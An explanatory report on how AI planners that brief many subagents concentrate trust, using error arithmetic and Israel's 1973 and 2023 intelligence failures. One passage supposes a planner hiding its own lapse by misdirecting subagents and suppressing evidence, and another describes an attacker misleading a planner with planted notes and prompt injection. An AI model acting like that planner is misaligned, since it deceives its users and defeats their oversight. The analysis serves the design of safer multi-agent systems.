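# The risk of concentrating trust in a single AI planner that briefs many subagents

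## What does an AI planner do for its subagents?

Many AI systems now run as teams of agents. Commonly, one agent, the planner, takes a task from a person, breaks it into parts, writes instructions for several other agents (the subagents) and combines their results into a single answer. This is fast and can handle jobs too big for one agent, but it puts a lot of trust in the planner. If the planner misunderstands the task, every subagent may start from the same mistake, and when their reports agree, a reader will naturally take the agreement as confirmation. Intelligence services ran into this problem with human analysts decades before language models existed, and researchers have recently begun to measure it in AI systems.

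### Agents, windows and briefings

A language model is a program that writes text a fragment at a time, based on the text already in front of it. An agent is a language model with tools. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its programming agent, explains that without tools the model can only respond with text, while with them it can read files, edit them and run commands. The agent works in a loop in which the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads before choosing again.

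That text has a maximum length, called the context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 model of February 2026 had a million-token window in beta, or roughly 700,000 English words. Long jobs exceed even that. Since November 2025, Anthropic's chat software has summarized earlier messages when a conversation nears the limit, so an agent late in a job may be relying on a summary of how the job began. Anything outside the window has no effect on what the agent does, unless the model learned it in training or fetches it with a tool.

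A planner is an agent that can start other agents and give them work. Developers also call it an orchestrator, a lead agent, a main agent or a coordinator. Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents* defines a subagent as a helper with a narrow job, its own context window and limits on its tools.

A briefing is the set of instructions, facts and assumptions that the planner sends to a subagent. In ordinary prose, these are mixed together. For example, the instruction "Find the router setting that broke payments" includes the assumption that a router setting broke payments, but doesn't mark it as a guess.

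### One request from start to finish

Claude Research, a system that Anthropic described in June 2025, is a good example of what an AI planner does for its subagents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers parts of its design in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025).

Suppose a user asks which European cities have restricted cars in their centres, and whether the shops there lost trade. The planner reads the question and chooses an approach, such as assigning one subagent to each of five cities. Anthropic's engineers limited its choices by writing roles such as "search subagent" and "citations subagent" into the system's standing instructions and specifying how many agents to start. The planner then writes the briefings. The subagent assigned to Ghent might get a few lines on what to look for there and nothing about the other four cities.

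The five subagents search at the same time without interfering with one another, because none of them changes anything the others depend on. Each then sends back a report much shorter than the material behind it. A subagent that has read forty web pages might return one page. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, calls such reports "distilled findings". They are kept short to leave the planner's own context window free for the main task. The planner merges the five reports into an answer, the citations subagent handles the references, and the user receives a single text. This process doesn't require the planner to see the forty pages or the Ghent subagent to see the final answer.

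On Anthropic's internal research test, the team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent running Claude Opus 4, according to Epoch AI. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens, and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. Epoch AI attributes many of the gains from such systems to this extra token use. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that a planned team beats a single agent that uses about a quarter as many tokens, but rather weak evidence about how good the planning was.

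### The planner's four powers

This report uses a second, invented example from here on. A company's card payments have started to fail, and an engineer asks a planner why. The company changed its network the evening before. The planner concludes that the change is the cause, divides the network into nine parts, and assigns each part to a subagent. It tells each subagent that the network change broke payments and asks it to find the fault in its part. But the network change is harmless. Payments are failing because of an expired certificate, a digital credential that the payment server uses to prove its identity to other machines. Those machines refuse to connect once the certificate expires.

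The planner's first power is to choose the question its subagents answer. The engineer asked why payments were failing, but the planner asked the subagents where in the network the fault was. "An expired certificate" is not a possible answer to that question, so a subagent could do flawless work and still not help the engineer.

Next, the planner divides the work. The nine parts cover the whole network, so the search looks complete, but the certificate is in none of them. Dividing the work by type of evidence would have given the team a better chance, because it doesn't assume a cause. A subagent reading the payment server's error messages would probably have found the certificate within minutes. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), the launch announcement for a service that runs such teams, includes a code sample that divides a very similar job this way. An agent must investigate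 a rise in server errors over the previous 30 minutes and delegate "deployment, error, and dependency analysis" to subagents. But a human wrote that division into the request. When the planner chooses the division, a wrong theory of the cause can lead it to send every subagent to the wrong place.

The planner also selects what each subagent sees. Suppose the engineer had mentioned that the failures began exactly at midnight. That detail suggests an expiry date, but a planner that has already decided the network is at fault has little reason to include it in nine briefings about routers. The planner keeps selecting after the briefings, since one subagent's findings reach another only if the planner passes them along. Anthropic calls the planner an "information bottleneck" for this reason. In its example, one subagent reviews a program's security and another its architecture. If the first finds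 a flaw in the login system that affects the second's analysis, the planner has to notice the connection and tell the second. Details often get lost or "summarized away" after several such handoffs, and this can happen even when the planner has made no error about the task.

Finally, the planner judges the subagents' reports. Some of the nine reports will include oddities, because any large network has a few. The planner decides which of them point to the fault, which are noise, and whether a rejected certificate mentioned in one line is the cause or a side effect of the supposed network problem. Then it writes the conclusion. If the engineer reads only that, the planner alone has judged whether the reports support its theory.

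These four powers are an ordinary part of managing a human team. Human staff, though, usually have other ways to learn what is going on. They overhear things, remember last year's outage and can phone the engineer. A subagent may have only the briefing, its share of the material and whatever its tools can reach.

### Why one slice rarely exposes the error

One of the nine subagents might notice that the planner's theory is wrong, but this is unlikely. A subagent that searches its part of the network thoroughly and finds nothing wrong can't tell whether the whole network is fine or the fault is in one of the other eight parts. The briefing would lead it to expect a fault elsewhere, so an empty search gives it little reason to doubt the planner's theory.

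Together, the nine empty searches suggest that every part of the network is sound, which would mean the theory is wrong. Only the planner has all nine reports, and it also proposed the theory. It could reject the theory and start again, as a good planner often would, or it could suspect that a subagent missed something and send all nine back for a closer look.

In the pattern that Anthropic describes, the planner starts a subagent for one bounded job, and the subagent ends when it has returned its result. It doesn't see the merged answer, so it can't object if the planner misuses its report.

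Giving subagents more material helps with some of this. In the Claude Projects feature, which Anthropic redesigned in September 2026, every worker starts with the project's files, code repositories, instructions and memory, according to Anthropic's help pages. A worker with access to the whole repository can look beyond its assignment. A rule that the user states once in the project's instructions also reaches every new worker, according to Anthropic's *Claude がプロジェクトで進行中の作業を調整する*, the Japanese edition of the feature's documentation. This is convenient, but a false statement in the instructions would reach every new worker too.

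### Why developers build it this way, and how common it is

Anthropic advises most developers to start with a planner, saying that this arrangement handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination overhead. The planner keeps a coherent view of the goal while each subagent concentrates on one job. Some teams work without a central planner, but they can have other problems, such as two agents duplicating each other's work.

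The other attraction is speed. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's figure that running tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. Separate context windows also spare each model from processing material irrelevant to its part. These benefits shrink when the parts of a job depend heavily on one another. Epoch AI says it is an open question how much real work divides cleanly, though its researchers expect that the majority of economically relevant tasks do.

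Until recently a person often did the planning. *Anthropic Adds a Coordinator to Claude Projects for Running AI Work* (Smith, 2026) describes how a programmer who ran several Claude Code sessions at once had to split the work, decide which session touched which files and combine the results by hand. The redesign of 17 September 2026, which Anthropic's *Projects redesigned* announced as a beta feature of Claude Code, gave that job to a model. The user states a goal, and a coordinator decides what should become a separate thread of work, starts the threads and assembles the results. Each thread is a full agent session that can start subagents of its own, so a planner may direct other planners. According to Anthropic's documentation, the coordinator sees what the threads report but not every step they take.

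People keep some control over the process. Smith points out that code changes arrive as pull requests, which a reviewer can inspect before they take effect, and that users can open any single thread or set how often the coordinator checks in. An engineer who uses these controls makes some of the judgments otherwise left to the planner. The controls would help less in the payments investigation, because a pull request shows a proposed change, and the problem there is a cause that nobody looked for.

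OpenAI also offers subagents in Codex, its programming agent. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) reported in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* that they became generally available on 16 March 2026, and found them very similar to Claude Code's. Current releases of Codex enable them by default, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. In September the Agents API gave outside developers the same capability in a public beta, with a main agent that coordinates subagents and combines their results. Anthropic extended the new Projects to its Team and Enterprise plans, also in beta, on 30 November.

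As of late 2026, two of the leading AI companies sell planner-led teams as a standard feature, and OpenAI reports millions of users for Codex and its workplace version of ChatGPT. How much of those users' work goes through a planner is harder to document than whether the feature is available.

### Mistaken, misled, or with aims of its own

The planner in the payments example was looking for the true cause and had a plausible reason to suspect the network, but it was wrong. Most of the problems developers meet day to day are probably honest mistakes like this one.

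Others can also mislead a planner. Suppose an attacker has broken into the company's systems and wants to keep the engineers busy elsewhere. The attacker adds a false note to the maintenance records, saying that last night's network change caused payment failures at another site. The planner believes the note and briefs nine subagents accordingly. Its reasoning may be sound given what it has read. An attacker can go further and plant text disguised as an instruction to the agent, a technique called prompt injection.

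The third possibility is that training has left the planner pursuing something other than what its user asked for. Suppose it was supposed to renew the certificate, let it lapse, and is now trying to hide the lapse by sending the subagents to search the network, where they won't find it.

All three planners could send an identical briefing, so a subagent can't tell from the briefing which of them wrote it. They differ in how they respond to contrary evidence. A mistaken planner may well correct its error when shown the rejected certificate. A misled planner may do so too, provided the evidence comes through a channel that the attacker doesn't control. A planner that is hiding the lapse can use the same four powers to suppress the evidence, by leaving it out of the next briefing or dismissing it in the final report. Better subagents do little to prevent this if only the planner reads their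 findings.

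## Why can many subagents share one mistake?

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a result, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, that helps explain why people trust a group's agreement. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance of picking the correct answer, above one half, and the voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then the majority in a group of three or more (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) is right more often than one voter alone, and its chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is instead more likely to be wrong than right, larger groups do worse than smaller ones.

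AI developers rely on the same logic when they put one question to several models and take the most common answer. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) traces several current techniques to that logic, including majority votes over repeated answers from a single model and panels of models that judge another model's work.

### Nine subagents and one briefing

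Suppose the planner in the payments investigation sends all nine subagents the same briefing and asks each of them whether last night's network change broke payments, instead of dividing the network among them. It then accepts the majority's answer.

With a sound briefing, each subagent is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least five of the nine are wrong on the same job, which happens 1.96% of the time. So the vote cuts the error rate by about 90% compared with a single subagent.

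Now suppose the planner's briefing is wrong in 5% of jobs. It might state, for instance, that someone checked all the certificates that morning. If every subagent believes this and blames the network, all nine are wrong together and the vote has nothing to correct. The team fails in that 5% of jobs, and in 1.96% of the remaining 95%:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0196 = 0.069, or about 6.9%.

| Subagents | Majority wrong, briefing always sound | Majority wrong, briefing wrong 5% of the time |
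|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| 99 | practically 0% | 5.0% |

More generally, if the briefing is wrong with probability b, and a majority of n well-briefed subagents is wrong with probability M(n), the team is wrong with probability b + (1 − b) × M(n). Adding subagents shrinks M(n) toward zero but doesn't change b, so the team's error rate can't fall below b. In the example, going from nine subagents to 99 cuts the team's error rate from 6.9% to 5.0%. Keeping nine subagents and cutting the planner's error rate from 5% to 3% would lower the team's error rate to 4.9%, presumably for a lot less money.

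The assumption of independence fails here. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, describe an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and watches the first ten jurors vote "not guilty". Those votes help a great deal in predicting the eleventh, because the observer can infer that the evidence is misleading and that the eleventh juror has seen it too. They would not help if the jurors erred independently. In the same way, an engineer who knows about the expired certificate and sees eight subagents blame the network can guess that the ninth will too.

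Subagents can share a mistake without communicating, because they have all read the same briefing and can all pick up its errors. People often try to protect a group's independence by keeping its members apart. Separate context windows keep subagents apart, but they don't protect them from an error in the briefing.

Dietrich and List proved a version of the jury theorem for jurors who all see the same evidence. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Adding jurors cancels out individual mistakes in reading the evidence, so the majority gets closer to the verdict an ideal reader would reach, but that verdict is still wrong if the evidence is misleading.

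### The same problem in machinery

Engineers have long dealt with this problem in equipment with backups. Say a plant has three pumps and needs only one. If each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. But the pumps may share a power supply, or the same technician may have fitted the same wrong seal to each. When one such problem disables several components, engineers call it a common-cause failure, and risk assessments of nuclear power plants have included these failures for decades.

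The beta-factor model is the simplest way to calculate the probability of failures from a shared cause. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failure probability, Q, comes from shared causes that disable every component at once, and that the rest comes from causes that affect each component independently. If Q is 0.01 for each of the three pumps and β is 10%, a shared cause disables all three with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or once in 1,000 attempts. That is a thousand times the probability calculated by assuming the pumps fail independently, even though 90% of each pump's failures are independent.

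The payments team fits this model exactly. Each subagent is wrong 24% of the time, and the briefing causes 5 of those 24 percentage points, so β, the briefing's share of each subagent's errors, is about 21%. But the briefing causes 73% of the team's errors, because the vote filters out most of the others. An engineer who tested one subagent at a time could easily conclude that the briefing was a minor problem.

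*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies a beta-factor model to teams of language-model agents. It points out that copying the last agent in a chain cannot correct an error that every copy receives from an earlier stage. In the paper's experiment, three models read saved web pages about nine chemicals and listed each chemical's official hazard statements. A majority vote corrected 36 of the 37 cases in which one model failed. But the researchers had chosen the pages in advance, so no earlier agent could give all three models the wrong page, and the vote only had to correct mistakes in reading.

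Their model also has a second lower limit on the error rate, because whatever combines the votes can fail too. They calculated that a combining step that failed 5% of the time would largely erase the vote's advantage over the middle-ranked of their three models. In a planner-led team, the planner combines the subagents' reports. If it misjudged them in 5% of jobs, independently of whether its briefing was sound, the payments team's error rate would rise from 6.9% to about 11.5%. In practice the two failures probably overlap, since a planner with a wrong theory will tend to interpret the reports to fit it. The total would then be lower than 11.5%, but the planner would also be less likely to catch its own bad briefing from the reports.

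### How many opinions is that, really?

Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than they would by chance. Statisticians measure the correlation between two agents' errors with ρ (rho), which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always err on the same questions. We can use ρ to calculate how many independent agents would provide as much information as a correlated group.

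Score each agent's answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the variance of that score, a measure of how much it varies from job to job. The average of n independent scores has variance v/n, which is why averages become steadier as groups grow. If the scores are correlated, every pair of agents adds a covariance of ρv. There are n variances and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the average is

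(nv + n(n − 1)ρv) / n² = (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A group of m independent agents would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Twenty agents with ρ = 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent agents. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at that correlation no number of agents can count as more than two. In the payments example, any two subagents are both wrong in 8.8% of jobs, compared with 5.8% if their errors were independent, and ρ is one sixth. The nine subagents therefore count as 3.9 independent ones, and 99 would count as 5.7.

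This number measures how much independent information a group provides. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) warns that it does not predict how often the majority will be right. Two groups can have the same average correlation even if a mistake is spread across nearly everyone in one and concentrated in a small clique in the other.

Models can have strongly correlated errors even without a planner. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges out of five models by prompting each one in two ways. With an average ρ of 0.21, the ten judges counted as about 3.5 independent ones. Three models with higher accuracy, each from a different company (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), counted as only 1.4. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models with ρ of about 0.52 counted as roughly 1.6. Similar training may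 be part of the reason, though Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. Subagents often run on the same model, so the 2.0% error rate that the payments team achieves with a sound briefing is probably too optimistic for a real team.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose all nine subagents, each right 80% of the time, return the same answer. If their errors were independent, this would be overwhelming evidence that the answer is correct. All nine would be right in 13.4% of jobs (0.8⁹) and all wrong in about one job in two million (0.2⁹), so the odds in favour of the answer would be 262,144 to 1.

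The planner described earlier writes a wrong briefing 5% of the time. Over 10,000 jobs, that means 500 wrong briefings, each of which leads to a unanimous wrong answer. In the other 9,500 jobs the briefing is sound, but the subagents still make mistakes of their own, so they are unanimously right in only about 1,275. Of the roughly 1,775 unanimous answers, 500 are wrong, or 28%. Unanimous agreement therefore raises the probability that the briefing was wrong from 5% to 28%. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, by counting cases.

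Beyond the first few subagents, each additional one that agrees makes it more likely that they are all wrong. One subagent alone has a 24% chance of being wrong. If three agree, the chance falls to 10.6%, but if 20 agree, it rises to 82%, because 20 subagents who each err a fifth of the time would almost never all agree unless something had influenced them in the same way. On these assumptions, the majority in an eight-to-one split is much more likely to be right than a unanimous nine. A wrong briefing would have misled all nine, so the split shows that the briefing was sound, and a majority of eight is then wrong only about once in 16,000 cases.

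The effect also appears in human testimony. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates what happens when witnesses pick a suspect out of a police line-up that may be biased against that suspect without the court knowing. If 1% of line-ups are biased, and the suspect is as likely to be innocent as guilty at the outset, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The paper connects this result to a rule in the Talmud that freed a defendant if every judge found him guilty of a capital crime.

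The 28% depends on the strong assumption that a wrong briefing produces perfect agreement while a sound one leaves plenty of room for mistakes. Dietrich and List instead assume that jurors misread misleading evidence as often as they misread sound evidence, which makes unanimity about equally likely in both cases. With the payments team's numbers, and two answers that start out equally likely, a unanimous answer would then be wrong about 5% of the time. If the subagents were very accurate, each erring only 2% of the time, a unanimous answer would be wrong about 6% of the time, even if the planner's bad briefings always misled all of them.

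How worrying unanimity should be depends on the team. But in all of these cases, the chance of a bad briefing starts at 5% and agreement doesn't lower it, because subagents are at least as likely to agree when the briefing is wrong as when it is right. An engineer who needed to be 99% sure of the briefing could not become so by adding subagents. Agreement is still useful evidence that the subagents haven't made individual mistakes.

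Real panels also do worse than independence would predict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models that no planner had briefed judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

A lack of disagreement can be a warning sign. Nine independent subagents, each right 80% of the time, should be unanimous in only about one job in seven. If a real team with that accuracy agreed nearly every time, someone should find out why. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall in disagreement a "dissent deficit", and caution that easy questions or differences in accuracy between advisers can also produce one. Only the part of the shortfall that these factors don't explain is evidence of connected errors.

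### What the arithmetic leaves out

The 5% and 20% figures are invented, as is the assumption that every subagent always follows the briefing. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) studies voters who copy an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise use their own judgment. When the leader is as reliable as the voters, the correlation ρ is the square of that probability. In that case, subagents that copied the planner half the time would have ρ = 0.25 and count as at most four independent opinions, however many there were.

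A large enough group of subagents will outvote a wrong planner if each subagent copies the planner less often than a certain threshold. If subagents are right 80% of the time on their own, that threshold is 37.5%. At that rate, when the planner is wrong, a subagent ignores it 62.5% of the time and is right in 80% of those cases, so it is right exactly half the time. If subagents copy more often, each is wrong more often than right, and by Condorcet's theorem adding subagents makes a wrong majority more certain. Real subagents may have difficulty staying below the threshold, since even their own judgment rests largely on material that the planner selected.

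A subagent can also object to a wrong briefing. If each of the nine independently had a 10% chance of spotting and reporting the error, at least one would do so 61% of the time. Whether real subagents object that often would need to be measured, and an objection helps only if the planner acts on it. The planner may also catch the mistake itself, for example when a log contradicts its theory. If it corrected half of its bad briefings before the subagents' work was final, the floor would fall from 5% to 2.5%.

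Many jobs aren't decided by a vote. In a search, one subagent that finds the rejected certificate may be enough, because it can show the others the evidence. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), when agents exchange their reasoning, one with a correct step can present an argument that the others can verify. Other jobs, such as writing nine pieces of a program that have to work together, fail if any piece is wrong. With the same 20% error rate, a well-briefed team would almost never fail at the first kind of job but would fail 87% of the time at the second. These differences change only the second term of the formula. If every subagent follows a wrong briefing and fails, the team's failure rate still can't fall below b.

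The formula also assumes that a briefing helps. Suppose that subagents working only from the engineer's original message would each err 40% of the time, still independently. A majority of nine would then be wrong 27% of the time, nearly four times the briefed team's 6.9%. A team of nine is much better off with this planner, even though the planner causes most of the errors that remain. With 99 subagents, the unbriefed team would do better, with a majority wrong only about 2% of the time, compared with 5% for the briefed team.

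## How did one assessment mislead Israel in 1973 and 2023?

Those calculations rest on invented error rates, but Israel has twice had many trained people work from one wrong assessment. On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack, starting a war that killed more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers. On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Islamist group that governed the Gaza Strip, led an attack across the border that killed about 1,200 people. Before both attacks, Israel's intelligence services had plenty of evidence in their own files that contradicted the assessment, but no one acted on it.

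### The Concept

The assessment of 1973 was so familiar to Israeli officers that they called it "the Concept". It had two premises:

1. Egypt would not go to war until it had the means to counter Israel's air force, above all by striking its main airfields.
2. Syria would not launch a full-scale war without Egypt.

In 1973, Israeli analysts believed that Egypt wouldn't attack without the long-range bombers it wanted, and that Syria wouldn't attack without Egypt. Egypt still lacked the bombers, so they concluded that neither country would attack. Anyone who accepted both premises could rule out war on two fronts by studying Egypt's air force alone, regardless of tank movements.

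Good evidence supported the first premise. Israel had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's previous president, was secretly passing Israel documents showing that Egypt's leaders wanted bombers before they fought again. But in October 1972, President Anwar Sadat settled on a smaller war that didn't require bombers. His army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land on the far side, within range of Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles, which could keep Israeli planes away. Israeli analysts kept using the premise even though it was now out of date.

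The second premise was right, since Syria did wait for Egypt. But it led analysts to extend their mistake about Egypt to the Syrian border, when they might otherwise have judged the build-up there separately.

### One agency with the national estimate

*Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) traces the structure behind this error to the country's first years. Aman, the army's intelligence branch, had the largest staff of analysts and advised the whole government on the likelihood of war. Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, and Shin Bet, the domestic one, concentrated on operations. Israel had no body like Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee to bring the agencies' views together. In 1963, a commission recognized this danger and proposed a stronger research department at the Foreign Ministry to counterbalance Aman, along with an intelligence adviser for the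 prime minister. The next government did not carry out most of these proposals.

In 1973 Aman decided what the reports meant, much as the planner in the payments investigation decides what the findings of nine subagents mean. Ministers could question Aman's conclusion, but they had no comparable staff to ask for a second assessment.

### How analysts read the troop movements

In April and May 1973, reports of a coming Egyptian attack led the chief of staff, David Elazar, to raise the army's readiness. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence (Aman), judged war unlikely. When no war came, Zeira's judgment looked better and the next alert became harder to justify.

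To mislead Israel, Egypt and Syria only had to supply details that fitted the theory it already held. Egypt began a large exercise on 1 October 1973. It had called up and released reservists many times that year, so new troop movements looked routine. It also announced leave for officers who wanted to make a pilgrimage to Mecca, and it told most of its own soldiers about the war only hours before they crossed the canal. Syria's build-up looked defensive, because Israeli pilots had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft on 13 September and Syria had reason to fear further clashes.

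Some Israelis read the signs correctly. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Southern Command, wrote on 1 October and again on 3 October that the exercise might be cover for real preparations. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, didn't pass the papers on, because headquarters had already concluded that the exercise was only an exercise.

On 5 October 1973, after new aerial photographs showed Egyptian forces along the canal in unprecedented strength, Aman's analysts issued a long paper that listed the signs of an attack in detail. Near the end, Lieutenant Colonel Yona Bandman, the head of the Egyptian desk, added that Egypt's view of the balance of forces hadn't changed, so the probability of an attack was low. That conclusion came from the Concept, and it would have been the same for almost any deployment the paper described.

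The delay mattered because most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, and a full mobilization took about two days. The army's plans assumed that Aman would give at least 48 hours' warning. On 5 October Elazar put the regular forces on their highest alert but didn't call up the reserves, because he expected clearer signs if war was coming. That night the head of Mossad, Zvi Zamir, met Marwan in London, and before dawn he sent word that the war would begin that day. Elazar then asked for a full mobilization. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, wanted a smaller one, and Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large call-up at about nine in the morning. The attack began at two that afternoon. Fewer than 500 soldiers held the forts along the canal, and about 180 Israeli tanks on the Golan Heights faced some 1,400 Syrian ones.

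### The Agranat Commission and the devil's advocates

In November 1973 the government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In its interim report of April 1974, the commission criticized the Concept by name and recommended dismissing Zeira, Zeira's deputy, Bandman and Gedalia. It also held Elazar responsible but declined to judge Dayan. Many Israelis were furious that soldiers took the blame for a failure that politicians had shared, and Meir announced the government's resignation nine days after the report.

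The commission found that Aman's dominance was a primary cause of the failure, according to Roll. It proposed appointing an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, strengthening the Foreign Ministry's research unit, creating an analysis unit in Mossad, and limiting Aman to military questions. The Foreign Ministry set up a research department and Mossad eventually had its own analysts, but Aman kept the leading role. Zamir, who had run a rival agency and so wasn't a neutral observer, later blamed Aman's resistance and rivalries in the cabinet, where other ministers didn't want Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin to gain more power over intelligence. In the 2000s, three more panels examined the structure of Israeli intelligence, which suggests that the first two hadn't settled it.

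Aman also created a devil's advocate unit, whose members are assigned to argue against its analysts' prevailing view, whatever they themselves believe. Israelis know the unit as Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite appears to be true". Its head, a colonel, reports directly to the head of Aman, so the research chief whose work the unit criticizes can't suppress its papers.

The unit's record before 2023 was modest. Its head said in 2008 that its contrary assessments had not often proved right. One exception came in 2000, when Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon. Other analysts predicted major fighting, but the unit correctly expected the armed group Hezbollah to keep the border mostly quiet. A unit that disputes usually sound assessments will usually be wrong. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that its staff did poor work, but it gives busy readers a reason to discount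 the unit's next paper.

### "Hamas is deterred"

Israeli officers studied the 1973 surprise for decades. Yet Milshtein argues in *50 years and one day* (2026) that groupthink and contempt for the enemy returned before the 2023 Hamas attack. This time the assessment was that Israel had deterred Hamas. In *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), the political scientist Janice Gross Stein divides this assessment into two beliefs, that Hamas didn't want a major war and that it couldn't mount a large attack anyway.

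The first belief had evidence behind it, just as the Concept did. Hamas stayed out of the fighting in August 2022 and again in May 2023, when Israel struck Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza. Israel was letting in money from Qatar and giving thousands of Gazans permits to work in Israel, so Hamas seemed to have a lot to lose. Each belief also made it easier to dismiss evidence against the other. Analysts who believed Hamas didn't want a war could take its invasion rehearsals for show, and if they believed it couldn't fight one, they could dismiss its leaders' promises of war.

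In February 2025, the army published inquiries into its failures before the October 7 attack. One concluded that the beliefs about Gaza were "rooted and deep" and that nobody had meaningfully tried to question them over the years, according to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*. Another found that Aman's analysts looked for explanations that fitted the prevailing account. Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports that they preferred "harmony and synchronization" to debate and created "an illusion of certainty".

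Roll points out that Aman alone had the mandate to assess Egypt and Syria in 1973, but by 2023 it shared responsibility for assessing Gaza with Shin Bet. The Agranat Commission had hoped that more assessors would bring more points of view, but the two agencies held the same view of Gaza. Shin Bet learned of Hamas's invasion plan as early as 2018 and, like Aman, didn't consider it a realistic threat, according to Michigan Public's (2025) account of Shin Bet's own inquiry.

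### The captured plan

Israeli officers called Hamas's plan "Jericho Wall". An outline reached them in 2018, and in the spring of 2022 Unit 8200, Aman's electronic intelligence unit, obtained a detailed version. It called for a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns on the border fence, and gunmen on paragliders and motorcycles who would seize bases and villages and take hostages. Hamas's attack in October 2023 closely matched this plan.

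Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, which draws on testimony to an army review panel, reports that most of the senior officers who discussed the plan saw it as a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build, not as something it was about to carry out. Southern Command's most extreme scenario had several dozen attackers crossing the border at six to eight points. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* reports that the army later counted about 5,500 attackers and 114 breaches in the fence. A Southern Command document from November 2022 spent one of its roughly 60 pages on a large above-ground assault, which it called a "raid".

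Several people who might have judged Hamas's plan differently lacked key information. Some officers who reviewed the plan in its last year didn't know that its core dated from 2018, so they couldn't see that Hamas had been developing it for five years. Nobody told the chief of staff, Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, that it existed until two weeks into the war. Major General Shlomi Binder, who ran the division that directs Israel's forces, was never briefed on it either, according to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*. Aman had judged the plan unrealistic, so there seemed to be little reason to send it to senior commanders, who then had no chance to disagree.

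### The people who objected

Only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers in Aman insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan, according to the same testimony. Shortly before the attack, one soldier wrote to senior officers that Hamas had rehearsed it and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". IDA, an American defence research institute, identifies the writer as "V", a sergeant in Unit 8200, but Stein attributes the warning to a lookout on the border.

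The lookouts, young women who monitored the fence through cameras, saw Hamas drones close to the border every day and watched fighters at a training camp practise attacks on an exact copy of an Israeli observation post. One of them recalled that commanders regarded them as the army's eyes and left others to interpret what the lookouts saw. On 19 September 2023, intelligence officers in the Gaza Division circulated a report on Hamas units that were practising raids and hostage-taking, but officers there remained convinced that a major ground attack was impossible.

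Some officers in Southern Command did worry about a limited attack around Yom Kippur, which fell on 24–25 September. By Stein's account, they proposed striking first and the army's leaders refused, but sent extra infantry to the border. The army denies that it considered a strike. When no attack came, commanders concluded that the show of force had worked and that deterrence was sound. As in the spring of 1973, they grew more confident in their theory after an alarm that should have led them to test it.

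The devil's advocate unit objected that same week. Its head sent two papers, on 21 and 26 September, to the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. The officer repeated the argument at Aman's annual assessment conference on 26 September and at a weekly debate before the head of Aman the next day. This account comes from a letter the officer wrote after the attack. Israeli television obtained the letter, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* describes it. The officer has an obvious interest in this version of events, but many people received the papers and could have contradicted it.

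The letter warned that Hamas would soon start a "confrontation" because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority seemed to be recovering. This contradicted the belief that Hamas wanted quiet. As quoted, the letter didn't mention an invasion or the captured plan, so it didn't challenge the belief about Hamas's abilities. Even a reader who fully accepted the warning might have prepared for a few days of rocket fire. The junior officers had challenged the belief about Hamas's abilities, using evidence from the plan and the exercises. An assessment that combined both objections would have come close to describing the actual attack.

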